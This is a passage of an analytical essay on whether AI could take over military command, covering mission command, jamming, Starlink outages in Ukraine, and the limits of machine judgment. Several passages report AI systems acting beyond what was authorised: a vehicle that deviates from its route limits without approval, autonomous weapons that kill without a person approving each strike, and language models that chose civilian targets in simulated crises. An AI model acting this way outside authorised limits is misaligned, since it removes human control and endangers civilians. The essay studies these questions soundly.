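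The outcome depends on how well the battalion commander explained the purpose. If reinforcements were due to arrive by that road at dawn and nobody had told A, its initiative would have been a serious mistake.

How well mission command works also depends on how predictable the companies are to each other. Suppose two companies without contact must cover two river crossings, one each. If they choose at random, they cover both half the time. If each independently makes the choice its neighbor expects 90 percent of the time, they cover both 82 percent of the time. But if ten companies all have to choose as expected, the chance of success falls to 35 percent, the same as for the ten-step plan. Mission command therefore works best when each unit has to fit its actions to those of only a few neighbors.

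One of the Army's own examples of mission command is the invasion of Sicily in July 1943, when high winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers across the island. Small groups attacked whatever enemy forces they found, cut telephone lines and blocked roads, and some German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure. The example shows that the method can work, but it was a fairly easy case, because almost any damage behind enemy lines helped the landing and the groups seldom needed to coordinate their actions.

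In March 1945, General J. Lawton Collins's VII Corps had to meet the Ninth Army at Paderborn to surround the German forces in the Ruhr. One of his division commanders was killed on the way, but the division resumed operations the next day. When German resistance held up the advance near Paderborn, Collins contacted the Ninth Army's commander and proposed meeting at Lippstadt instead. The two forces met there on April 1 and trapped nearly 350,000 soldiers. Shared intent had kept both forces moving toward each other, but they still had to talk to agree on a new meeting place. Collins's corps issued only 20 field orders in the European campaign, though he visited his commanders constantly and his staff sent a memorandum every day.

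### Sharing information without requiring permission

When networks improve, senior officers are tempted to take decisions back from their subordinates, because a general who can watch a firefight on a screen may start directing it. *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment* (Galey, 2026), an essay for the Mitchell Institute, an American aerospace think tank, proposes sharing information as widely as possible while leaving most decisions to the people closest to the action. Galey, an Air Force major, borrows the idea of coupling from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a tightly coupled system, each step depends on the one before, with little slack, so a small fault can spread. If every action needs permission from headquarters, a delay there holds up the whole force.

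Galey's main example is the British air defense of 1940, which combined reports from radar stations and ground observers into one picture and passed it to sector stations that directed the fighters. He says the sector stations also launched the fighters. The group headquarters above them usually decided which squadrons to send, but these headquarters were still a level below the head of Fighter Command. Galey would keep decisions central only if they risked escalation, used very scarce assets or had irreversible consequences, and he wants planners to justify each exception.

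The British system ran largely on telephone lines across friendly territory. A modern force would have to share information about the battle over links that the enemy attacks, and a pilot who loses the link loses both current information and the ability to ask permission. Knowing the commander's intent can let the pilot act without permission, but it can make up for only part of the missing information.

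Too much information can also be a problem. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Major C. Wayne Culbreth warns that the Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2), which combines data on intelligence, artillery, supply and airspace, could overwhelm company commanders. A brigade commander may have a staff of 150 to interpret the data. A company commander may see much the same data on one tablet in a basement under shellfire, helped by a deputy who is also handling supplies and a first sergeant who is also moving the wounded.

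Culbreth imagines a system that cuts the time from detection to strike from ten minutes to thirty seconds but makes the company commander watch six chat streams and three video feeds. The company might strike faster and still fight more slowly. He also expects brigade staffs to use the network to send instructions straight to companies and platoons. He gives reasons for these warnings but no measurements of how NGC2 affects commanders. The warnings are timely because NGC2 is spreading. III Armored Corps is receiving a basic version, according to DefenseScoop's *next generation command and control* coverage, although the timing of the wider rollout depends on money (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

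Culbreth wants to limit which headquarters can send orders to whom, and to use AI to show company commanders only the information relevant to their mission. He is developing such tools. Commanders would still formally make the decisions, but Johnson's warning about orientation applies because the software would determine what they know.

### Why armies keep decisions central

Militaries praise mission command more than they practice it. Galey calls it "under-realized in practice" in the Air Force, which grew used to central control during decades of counterinsurgency with secure communications. This weakens any claim that mission command already solves the coordination problem, but it does not show that machines would solve it better. A ruler who distrusts his officers may still prefer a machine that follows orders to a colonel who acts on his own judgment.

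Some operations also need close control. When German armor moved through the Ardennes in May 1940, junior leaders who ignored the march plan caused so much trouble that General Ewald von Kleist threatened offenders with the death penalty. Days later, at the Meuse River, the same army needed its officers to act on their own. The US Army accepts tighter control for river crossings and helicopter assaults, and looser control for a pursuit.

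Scarce weapons are a harder problem for mission command. Suppose three brigades have four long-range missiles each. One finds eight important targets and the others find one each. With fixed shares, the brigades can strike only six of the ten targets, and six missiles go unused. A shared stock would cover all ten. Someone also has to keep the missiles away from friendly aircraft. But a commander can set the priorities and let software match missiles to targets, so the need for central allocation supports machine control more than automated command.

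Mission command also depends on trust, which takes years to build. Collins's staff had served with him almost without interruption since before the Normandy landings. The Army expects large wars to mix units that have never worked together, and asks commanders to assume a basic level of trust based on common doctrine. Mosaic warfare, which keeps recombining units, would make trust harder to build.

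McGiffin (2024) asks in *Mission (Command) Complete* whether armies still need mission command. He thinks they delegated because headquarters were too far from the fighting to decide in time. Networks and AI could remove that delay, and autonomous weapons could replace some subordinate units and move control back up the chain of command. Centralizing control this way would require communication links that survive jamming. The argument also leaves out Moltke's other reason for delegating, that one commander cannot attend to everything, although an advocate of central control could answer that a machine might be able to.

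### Whether the subordinate can be a machine

Mission command has so far meant delegating to people. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) extends it to machines. Much of the debate over military robots concerns "meaningful human control", in which an operator oversees a machine and can step in. The paper argues that this fails when the enemy cuts the link or there is no time to intervene. It proposes that a person instead command the machine as they would a human subordinate, by stating an intent and setting limits.

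They reassess six principles of mission command on which Robert Bunker rated machines in a 2020 paper for the Association of the United States Army.

| Principle | Can a machine meet it? Bunker's rating | Rating in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | In some contexts | Yes, in a functional sense |
| Commander's intent | In some contexts | Yes |
| Mission orders | In some contexts | Yes |
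| Disciplined initiative | In some contexts | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Machines fail on trust because they cannot trust a commander, even though a commander can gain confidence in them. This may matter less than it seems, because human subordinates need that trust partly so that they will act without fear of blame, and a machine has no such fear. The rating for risk acceptance is more doubtful. A machine can calculate a risk, but accepting one in command also means answering for the result.

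The new ratings are the researchers' judgments, illustrated with a fictional story. An uncrewed vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery. It offers three routes, and the commander chooses one that is partly hidden. The commander tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the travel time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 percent, which on a 40-minute journey would exceed the limit by 48 seconds. The vehicle sends a message, but the message fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour afterwards.

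The Army's doctrine requires a human driver who cannot reach the commander to depart from unsuitable orders. If a machine followed the same rule, its limits would loosen just when nobody could stop it. That may be acceptable for an ambulance. For a vehicle carrying missiles, a commander would probably want some limits to hold whatever happened, such as a ban on firing outside a marked area. The vehicle would then sometimes do nothing when a good lieutenant would have acted, but the commander would probably accept that.

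Mission command therefore only partly supports the skeptics' case, because it is an argument against central coordination but can justify delegating to a machine as easily as to a captain. The automated force Lacey describes in Small Wars Journal would also work from a commander's intent, but one far longer than the paragraph the Army wants. A captain can work from a paragraph because training and ordinary human knowledge supply the rest. Current AI models have absorbed much of both, so they may need less instruction than Lacey expects, but commanders have less basis for predicting how a model will fill the gaps than how an officer they have known for years will.

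Responsibility also works differently when the subordinate is a machine. Under Army doctrine, commanders can delegate authority but remain responsible for what their subordinates do, and the subordinates answer to them. Kleist could threaten his officers with punishment, and one of them, Heinz Guderian, could offer to resign over an order to pause. Neither has an equivalent for a machine. Hepworth and colleagues would give robots something like a rank, to mark which missions suit them, and would let a machine divide its mission and delegate the parts to other machines. A person would still set the overall intent, but machines would set the tasks at every level below, which amounts to automated command of that part of the force.

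Replacing crewed units with uncrewed ones makes this delegation hard to avoid. The frigate's radar vessel has no lieutenant aboard, so when it loses contact, either its software acts within limits or the vessel does nothing useful. The frigate's commander can still choose what the eight vessels attempt and how long each may act alone. But as a force keeps fewer people near the fighting, its mission command consists more of local machine autonomy and offers less of an alternative to relying on machines.

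## Jammed and broken communications as a limit on central machine command

A machine that commanded a whole force from one place would depend entirely on communications. It would have to receive reports of each unit's location and condition, what its sensors have found and whether its last attack worked. It would have to send out tasks, changes of plan, and the data that one vessel needs to hit a target another vessel has seen. An enemy can jam the radio signals, listen to them, break into the computers at either end, or destroy the satellites, aircraft and masts that relay messages.

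| Attack | Effect on reports coming in | Effect on orders going out |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Reports arrive late or never, so the machine works from an old picture | Units carry on with old orders |
| Interception | The enemy learns what the force has seen and where its units are | The enemy learns what the force is about to do |
| Cyber attack | False reports may look genuine | Units may get altered orders, or none |
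| Strikes on relays | Many units fall silent together | Many units lose contact together |

Hills, distance, bad weather and incompatible radios also break links, and forces sometimes switch off their radios because transmissions give away their position. A mosaic force is supposed to hide by transmitting less, but a central machine needs frequent reports from its units. Short, narrowly aimed transmissions only partly resolve this conflict.

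A human commander at a distant headquarters also needs links, but can manage with less traffic by delegating. A written order of 1,000 characters takes about 8,000 bits. Video from a drone might take 2 million bits a second, so one second of it uses as much capacity as 250 orders. Advocates of automation can reply that software aboard the drone could analyze the video and send back a line of text. That would save a lot of capacity, but the central machine would then receive only what the drone's software had recognized.

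### A plan that needs twenty links

Suppose a plan needs 20 links, and each works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. All 20 work at once about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). If every link has a second, equally reliable and independent path, such as a relay aircraft as well as a satellite, a link fails only when both paths do, which happens 0.25 percent of the time. All 20 links then work at once about 95 percent of the time (0.9975²⁰). If the plan instead has enough spare units to do without any two of its links, single paths are enough about 92 percent of the time.

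Jamming violates the assumption that paths fail independently, because one jammer can affect many radios in the same area. Suppose that when a link's first path fails, the second also fails half the time. Each link then works 97.5 percent of the time, and the chance that all 20 links work drops from 95 percent to about 60 percent.

If all 20 links run through one satellite service that works 95 percent of the time, all 20 work at once 95 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent if each link failed independently. But during the other 5 percent, the commander has no links at all. With independent failures, the commander would usually be missing one or two links and could work around them.

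Averages also don't account for the enemy's choice of when to jam. A link that works on 38 days out of 40 is available 95 percent of the time, but the enemy may jam it on the two days of its main attack.

### Lost drones in Ukraine

In 2023 researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and they considered Russian electronic warfare a major cause. Electronic warfare includes jamming radio links and feeding false signals to navigation systems.

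Ukraine uses jamming too. Russia launched 1,339 drones between the evening of July 1 and the morning of July 8, 2025, according to Ukrainian data reported by OSW (2025), a Polish research center. Ukraine reported shooting down 669 and listed another 444, a third of the total, as "locationally lost", meaning they disappeared without being shot down. Jamming probably accounts for many of these, but the count also includes decoys that Russia sends to fly until their fuel runs out.

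Russia and Ukraine have both adopted drones that trail a thin fiber-optic cable, which Russia began using widely in 2024. Jammers cannot affect the signal in the cable, though the cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag or break. The cable connects the drone only to its pilot. The pilot's link to headquarters is as exposed as before, so fiber-optic drones do little to help a central commander control the fighting.

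Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that software that finishes an attack after the communications link fails raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. These figures are estimates, not controlled trial results, but even a much smaller gain would explain why both sides want the software.

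### Satellite outages and restrictions

Satellite links are harder to jam, and both armies came to rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals by April 2025, according to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications*. Its units use them to talk to one another, coordinate artillery and fly drones, so a failure of this one service could disrupt a large part of the army's communications.

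On July 24, 2025, Starlink went down worldwide for about two and a half hours. *Starlink back online overnight* (Protz, 2025) quotes a company executive who blamed a failure of SpaceX's internal software. Forces News reported that Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said missions continued but crews carried out strikes without video. But Oleksandr Dmitriev, the founder of a system that pools video from thousands of drone crews, said that without the internet, "the ability to conduct combat operations is practically gone". Dmitriev's system is closer to what a central machine would need. Crews could continue their own missions for a while, but nobody could see the pooled picture. Euromaidan Press' *Frontline without internet* reports that a second major outage followed within two months.

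In February 2026 SpaceX cut off Starlink terminals that were not on a Ukrainian register. Almost all Russian coordination at the front had relied on unregistered terminals, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). Russian drone pilots had to pass information by radio, which a Ukrainian officer quoted in Post's *'Don't believe in fairy tales'* (2026) said he could intercept. OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system* (2026) says that Russian forces depended mainly on older equipment for several days. A Ukrainian defense adviser said that by February 9 Russia was delivering terminals for its own satellites to the front and using mesh networks more, in which devices relay one another's signals.

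Euromaidan Press reported that Ukrainian forces retook 201 square kilometers between February 11 and 15. Russia's loss of Starlink may have helped them, but OSW also recorded Russian advances elsewhere at about the time of the cut-off, including the capture of the town of Shakhove. The Star (2026) carried Ukrainian reports of fewer assaults and drones but cautioned that it was early to judge. The Russian army seems to have coordinated less well for a time but kept its ability to attack.

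Ukraine lost part of its own access that autumn. On October 14 Starshield, the military version of Starlink, stopped working above 160 kilometers an hour, according to a presidential adviser quoted in The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026). The adviser said Ukraine's forces had received no warning. One corps canceled missions and reported that connections could drop for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 kilometers an hour. At those speeds a drone flies 300 to 670 meters before its pilot regains control. The limit fell to 60 to 80 kilometers an hour the next day and then rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026).

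The defense minister announced on October 24 that full service had returned (ABC News, *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted*, 2026), but new limits followed in November. After three days of the new limits, every mission that used the service had reportedly failed (Kryzhanivska, *Ukraine Drone Brief*, 2026). In late November, Ukrainian military sources said that the limits now applied only over occupied land, where they were still causing heavy drone losses (Myronyshena, *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*, 2026).

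Who ordered the restrictions is still disputed. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) says that SpaceX acted at the White House's request, President Trump says he did not make the decision, and SpaceX has told Ukraine that the November problems were technical.

Cook (2026), in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, reports that a Ukrainian corps commander described the limits' effect on military operations in October as brief. Ukraine resumed its strikes on Russian oil refineries on October 15, the day after the limits began. Starlink does not work inside Russia, so the drones that attack refineries use other links, which let that part of the campaign continue.

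The United States is unlikely to cut off its own forces, so the restrictions are weak evidence about how an American machine commander would fare. The software fault of July 2025 is more relevant, because any military that sends most of its traffic through one service runs the same risk, even without enemy jamming.

### Letting command follow the links

Advocates of mosaic warfare expected broken links and designed their command process around them. Militaries usually choose a command structure and then try to build a network to support it. Clark and colleagues think the Pentagon's network projects have failed partly for this reason. They propose "context-centric" command, in which the command structure is adapted to the links that are available.

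1. The software finds out which vessels can reach one another. Each needs contact with only one neighbor, which passes its messages on.
2. Jamming cuts off the patrol ship and three of the uncrewed vessels from the rest. The software splits the force into two cells. The frigate's commander takes one and the patrol ship's captain the other, so that each directs only vessels within reach.
3. The software keeps related tasks together. If a strike on a missile battery depends on first silencing the radar beside it, one cell gets both tasks.
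4. Each commander still chooses the tasks and the plan, but the patrol ship's captain has almost no staff, so the software does most of the staff work.
5. The cells exchange data whenever a link returns. In between, each cell's software uses its own sensors and a model of the other cell's behavior to predict what the other is doing, so that the two neither collide nor attack the same target.

This design answers much of the skeptics' objection, because no single machine has to stay in contact with the whole force, and a person still commands each cell. But it depends heavily on the predictions. Just after the split, both cells have the same plan and can predict each other's actions fairly well. If the patrol ship then meets a submarine and turns away, the frigate's software may still predict that the patrol ship will silence the radar, and nobody will do it. Officers who rely on mission command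 can make the same mistake. Clark and colleagues did not show how long the predictions would stay useful, and their wargames assumed that at least one unit in a mosaic force could periodically hear from its commander.

A cell may also contain no people. If jamming isolates three uncrewed vessels, they can still finish their current task. But that task may become pointless an hour later, for example because the radar has moved. The vessels must then wait, go home or choose another task. Software that chose a new task and approved its own plan would exercise automated command on a small scale.

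### Training to fight with failing networks

Dougherty (2021), a former Pentagon strategist, argues in *More than Half the Battle* that the United States should stop trying to regain the information dominance it had over Iraq in 1991. The paper, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, draws on more than ten wargames set around 2030. The teams playing China and Russia attacked American information and command systems in a fairly consistent way, and they gained an advantage in nearly every scenario in which the American team used current methods.

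He wants American forces to train until they can fight well enough with degraded networks, and to degrade the enemy's networks in proportion. He compares this to night fighting, a persistent American weakness until after the Vietnam War. New equipment, doctrine and training then made American forces so good at it that they preferred to fight at night.

Dougherty proposes what he calls "loose" control, in which one commander remains in charge but units from different services deal directly with one another. Today, a fighter pilot who wants an Army rocket battery to strike a target may have to send the request up to a joint headquarters and wait for it to come down through the Army. Under loose control, the pilot's aircraft could task the battery directly.

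In simulations of attacks on Russian ground forces in eastern Latvia, forces under loose control found more of the enemy and delivered a larger share of weapons against moving targets. Loose control made little difference against fixed targets. Commanders in the wargames kept tight control over scarce weapons and over strikes on Russian or Chinese territory, which might widen the war. Loose control also wastes some weapons, increases equipment losses and allows less precise targeting, which could endanger civilians.

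The proposal requires less central coordination but more software. A pilot evading missiles has little attention for staff work, and Dougherty rejects giving every small unit its own miniature staff. He concludes that staff functions "will have to happen automatically".

Communications links will be more fragile for some militaries than for others. Dougherty says China and Russia are centralizing and automating their command, which should make them more dependent on communications. But they have buried and hardened fiber-optic networks, and they expect to fight near home, while American forces would rely more on radio and satellites over long distances. A central machine might therefore stay connected to fixed radars and launchers along a country's own coast, even if it lost its links to ships and aircraft farther out.

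### Why jamming favors local autonomy

Jamming is a good argument against having one machine direct a whole force from one place. It is also one of the strongest arguments for local autonomy, in which a weapon or small group acts without a link to higher headquarters, within limits people set beforehand.

The decisions left to the software can be narrow or broad. A drone can finish an attack on a vehicle that its pilot selected, search a marked area and attack any missile launcher it recognizes, or join a group that divides the launchers among its members. Each of these abilities makes the drone more useful when its link fails, but also takes a decision away from a person. In all three cases, a commander can still choose the task but may never see the particular target.

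Skeptics who rely on jamming to rule out a central machine commander concede a good deal to those who expect more automation. They cannot also promise that a person will approve every strike, because that approval often needs the same communications link the central commander would need. In a heavily jammed war, machines will probably make some decisions to kill without a person approving each one.

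Advocates could propose putting a copy of the command software on every vessel, so that the force would not depend on a single center. Copies with the same instructions might predict one another better than two officers could. But each copy would see only its own part of the battle, and copies that receive different reports may still reach different conclusions. A cut-off vessel, whether commanded by a person or a machine, is badly placed to decide if the whole force should abandon an operation.

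A person at headquarters can change the aim of an operation over a very poor link. Suppose a link works for only five minutes every six hours and carries 2,400 bits a second. It is useless for steering a drone or assigning targets minute by minute, but it can send a 1,000-character order with the new aim in about three seconds.

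## Whether machines have the data and judgment that command requires

Even with perfect links to every unit, a central machine would have to make sense of the reports and choose well. Skeptics give three main reasons to doubt that machines will do this. Some argue that war lacks the data and the agreed aims that AI needs. Others say that command takes a kind of reasoning that machine learning cannot supply. Skeptics also argue from how armed forces have used AI so far, with commanders still in charge. Most of this work dates from 2020 to 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since.

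### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

In *Prediction and Judgment*, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2022) argue that machine learning makes prediction easier and so makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. They use "prediction" to mean filling in any missing information, whether by recognizing a tank in a photograph or forecasting the weather. A decision also requires data, judgment and action, according to an account of their work by Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university.

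Judgment here means deciding how much each outcome is worth. A forecast gives the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much a person minds getting wet. Suppose a model puts the chance that a convoy is carrying missiles at 70 percent. A commander who thinks hitting a civilian convoy is as bad as destroying the missiles is good should strike, because the chance is above the 50 percent needed to justify it. A commander who thinks it is four times as bad should wait, because a strike would then require a chance above 80 percent.

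Better prediction would settle this disagreement, because both commanders would strike if the model could correctly estimate the chance at 99 percent. As models improve, identifying targets may therefore require less judgment, but choosing what to fight for still requires as much as before.

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that commercial AI works because peaceful societies supply standard data, frequent repetition and enforceable rules. Clark and colleagues compared their bidding system to a ride-sharing company, which has maps and records of many earlier trips. But wars are rare, the enemy hides and lies, and people on the same side disagree about what they want.

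He tests this against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published in 2017 for tasks that suit machine learning.

| Condition | Lindsay's view of war | Do the models of late 2026 change this? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs are well defined | Rarely true | Partly, since they can work from loose descriptions |
| Many past examples exist | Each war is different | Partly, since they need fewer examples |
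| Goals and feedback are clear | Goals are vague, disputed and shifting | Very little |
| The task needs no long reasoning from background knowledge | Command depends on it | Largely |
| Nobody needs a detailed explanation | Commanders must justify decisions, sometimes in court | Partly, but a person still has to answer for the result |
| Some error is tolerable | Often true, less so in nuclear operations | No |
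| The pattern changes slowly | The enemy keeps changing it | Partly, if the model adapts quickly |
| The task needs no physical skill | War is physical, even for staff officers | Very little |

The seventh condition is a problem for advocates of automation because, if AI makes war change faster, it also leaves machines with fewer stable patterns to learn from.

Lindsay concludes that machines do best at work that armies have already standardized, such as logistics, personnel and some intelligence analysis. That conclusion allows for the kind of machine control Clark and colleagues proposed.

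He also revives an objection from 1985, when the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on President Reagan's planned missile shield. Parnas argued that nobody could test the shield's software under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for. He wrote that programmers made military software reliable by repairing it in the field, sometimes flying out to ships by helicopter to do so. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

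Today's models can write and repair code much faster than the programmers Parnas had in mind, but they still cannot observe how an enemy will behave in a war that has not begun. Parnas's objection is strongest for very short wars, where the case for speed is also strongest. In a longer war, engineers have time to correct the software, but commanders also have time to make decisions themselves.

### Reasoning from thin evidence

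In *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, Hunter and Bowen (2023) make the bolder claim that more data or computing power will not give machines the judgment that command requires. They argue that machine learning is inductive, meaning that it generalizes from examples, whereas command requires abduction, or inferring the best explanation from incomplete evidence. In their view, one kind of reasoning cannot substitute for the other.

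Suppose the enemy's radios fall silent along one stretch of a river. An inductive reasoner looks at what followed earlier silences. If an attack came within two days in 30 of 100 cases, the chance of an attack is about 30 percent. An abductive reasoner asks what would explain both the silence and the disappearance of a bridging unit from its depot. The enemy may be about to cross the river, or it may be faking a crossing while it prepares to attack elsewhere. A reasoner can't get the idea of a faked crossing from a record of past silences unless somebody has already thought of it.

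Hunter and Bowen cite cases in which programs failed against unfamiliar opponents. In 2023 a human player beat a leading program at the board game Go by exploiting a weakness in its play. Another program defeated an F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights in 2020 but later failed against a simpler threat because it had adapted too closely to complex ones.

Skeptics consider undecidability the biggest hurdle to automated command. Mathematicians have proved that some kinds of question are undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can give the right answer in every case. Even the card game *Magic: The Gathering* can produce such questions, and war has far fewer fixed rules. But human generals don't have a procedure that always gives the right answer either. They look for a plan that is good enough, and a machine can do the same.

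### What the models of late 2026 can do

Hunter and Bowen wrote about "narrow" AI and said in a note that no known research program could lead to general AI. That now looks too confident. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's latest public model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He adds that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

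AI models have also proved major open problems in mathematics. The proofs they had learned from did not contain the answers, so the models had to find new ideas and check whether they held. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. An official of the foundation that runs the test said the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. Working out a game's rules from a few moves is very close to what Hunter and Bowen mean by abduction.

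The claim that models only generalize from data is therefore hard to maintain, at least in a sense that rules out this kind of reasoning. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a criticism of one type of military AI system may not apply to another.

A computer can check a formal proof line by line, but it cannot check a campaign plan that way. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt. After 500 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is about 99 percent, and the checker will identify it. Suppose the model instead writes 500 campaign plans, of which five would work. It has to choose one before the battle, and if it cannot tell good plans from bad ones, its chance of success is still 1 percent. Simulations can help it choose only if the simulated enemy behaves like the real one.

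Checking a model's output also matters in training. Hunter and Bowen cite research on how models can deteriorate when they are trained repeatedly on their own output. In mathematics, a checker can discard wrong answers before the model trains on them, but a model that practices on simulated wars may only get better at winning simulations. ARC-AGI-3 is similarly limited as evidence about command, because its games do not change their rules to deceive the player.

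Work that a computer cannot easily grade is a better guide. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as planning research projects. They judged the results by the standards they apply to human work, and the two leading models averaged 65 percent.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard for an Epoch employee. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. These habits would be dangerous in a headquarters, where staff have to notice the one report that contradicts their picture of the enemy and then give up that picture.

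Human staffs also become attached to their first ideas, and a research group's office differs from a command post. The models are improving quickly. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent in November, 17 points above the best result Epoch had published in October.

### What armed forces have used AI for

*AI, Automation, and War* (King, 2025) relies on interviews with 126 people, mostly insiders in the American, British and Israeli armed forces, defense ministries and technology companies. King, a professor of war studies at the University of Exeter, concludes that AI will not replace human commanders. He finds that militaries use it to process more data than people can, mainly for planning, targeting and cyber operations.

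The examples in *AI, Automation, and War* include a British Army tool for planning routes and an Israeli system, the Gospel, that generated 100 new targets a day. King compares AI in planning to a new form of mapmaking. A better map changes what a commander can attempt, but the commander still has to choose the destination. He also finds that the software needs constant human work. In Task Force Dragon, an American headquarters that supported Ukraine, civilian technicians worked beside the staff officers and kept adapting the programs.

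More recent planning projects largely follow this pattern. Thunderforge, which the Pentagon commissioned in March 2025, uses language models to draft plans and orders and to test courses of action in automated wargames. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists it among the American projects with human oversight built in. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) describes COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several courses of action. Both systems propose what to do, which goes well beyond sorting data.

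King's interviews are good evidence about what three countries did with the AI they had. They are much weaker evidence about what a better model could do, or about China, which the book covers in less depth. Officers also have a professional interest in believing that they remain necessary.

According to the University of Exeter's account of the book's launch, Simona Soare, who has run experiments with armed forces, raised a different objection. She suggested that AI may soon frame or even determine what a commander thinks, which goes further than Johnson's warning about orientation. Pfaff (2026) similarly argues in *Fighting with Data* that AI-enabled command systems both speed up thinking and spread it across a network of people and machines. Interviews about who makes the decisions could miss such a change.

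King also forecasts that AI will make individual strikes faster and campaigns slower. When both sides can find and hit whatever moves, large movements become very dangerous, and war may turn into "a long, slow struggle for small pieces of terrain". His main example is the months-long battle for the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut, and the effect of drones on movement in Ukraine supports his forecast. He extends the argument to Taiwan, which is much more speculative. An army that used AI to keep breaking through and advancing quickly would be evidence against the forecast.

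If King is right, commanders will usually have time to choose aims and approve plans. That weakens the argument from speed, though it doesn't show that a person would choose better than a machine.

### What a much more capable model would still face

Lindsay's point about conflicting aims still holds, though his doubts about machines' common sense and background knowledge have held up badly. In *The More Dismal Science*, Lindsay (2024) notes that a government may want more military power, lower costs, more influence and less uncertainty, but cannot get as much as it wants of all four. For example, revealing a secret weapon may deter an enemy, but it also gives the enemy a chance to prepare a defense.

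Suppose one plan would capture a port in 5 days with 900 casualties, and another would take 15 days with 300. The faster plan causes 60 extra casualties for each day it saves. A model could predict all these numbers correctly without being able to determine whether saving a day is worth 60 casualties. The answer may depend on whether an ally is about to make peace, or on how many losses the public will accept.

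Advocates can reply that a government could state its priorities in advance, as Lacey proposes, and that a model might apply them more consistently than a tired general. This would work for settled and stable priorities. If a cabinet is divided over what the port is worth, a machine can recommend an answer but has no authority to decide.

Machines will choose military targets when people let them. Drinkall had three language models make the decisions in 90 simulated crises. All three chose some civilian targets, but Meta's LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Google's Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may be more careful, but an army would still have to decide how careful they should be.

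An enemy that corrupts the data is also a lasting problem. Suppose the chance of an attack across the river is 10 percent on an ordinary day. The enemy's radios fall silent before 80 percent of attacks and on 20 percent of other days. A silence then raises the chance of an attack to about 31 percent (0.08/0.26). If the enemy learns that the defenders are watching for silences, it can turn off its radios on 80 percent of the other days too. A silence is then no evidence of an attack, and the chance stays at 10 percent however well the defenders reason.

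A more capable model could look for signs that are harder to fake, such as fuel deliveries, and might find them sooner than a human staff. But the enemy can also use a capable model to work out which signs the defenders rely on. This is a reason to doubt that machine command would be reliable, but it doesn't show that people would do better, because human commanders face the same problem.

Lindsay also expects AI to make coordination harder, because armies will use the technology to attempt more complex operations with more scattered forces. This may well be true, but advocates of automation can also cite it. If each improvement in software leads armies to attempt operations that only software can coordinate, people may find it harder to take coordination back from the software.

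### "Cannot command" and "need not command"

Skeptics often confuse the claim that machines cannot command with the claim that they do not need to. The claim that they cannot depends on the limits of current models, so it weakens as models improve. Hunter and Bowen tried to make it hold permanently by basing it on logic, but within about three years models were doing much of what the two had ruled out. A skeptic who relies mainly on this claim may have to give up more of it with each new model.

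The claim that machines need not command rests mostly on organization and physics, which a better model would change much less than it would change machine judgment. If hierarchy and delegation keep the number of decisions at the top manageable, the need for coordination alone does not force a government to automate command, however intelligent the machine is.

But a government might still automate command because it thought a machine's plans were better. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that the United States needs advanced AI to shape operational and strategic decisions in order to keep its competitive advantage. Speed is only part of that argument, and better plans would be attractive even in a very slow war. However, the government would need good evidence that the plans were better, which is hard to get before a war starts.

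## What wargames and experiments with machine-assisted command have measured

Before a war, a government can compare human and machine planning only in wargames, simulations and field exercises. The most direct evidence on dispersed forces comes from three wargames that Clark and colleagues ran for their 2020 report on mosaic warfare. More recent experiments have measured narrower things, such as how quickly software can match weapons to targets and how often officers accept its mistakes.

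### The three mosaic wargames

In each game, set in about 2035, two American teams separately fought the same enemy. In the first, they evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and helped its government against forces backed by a great power. In the second, they confronted a regional power that was attacking American allies. In the third and hardest, they had to weaken a network of radars, missiles and air defenses in Tanzania and Kenya during a wider war in the Indian Ocean.

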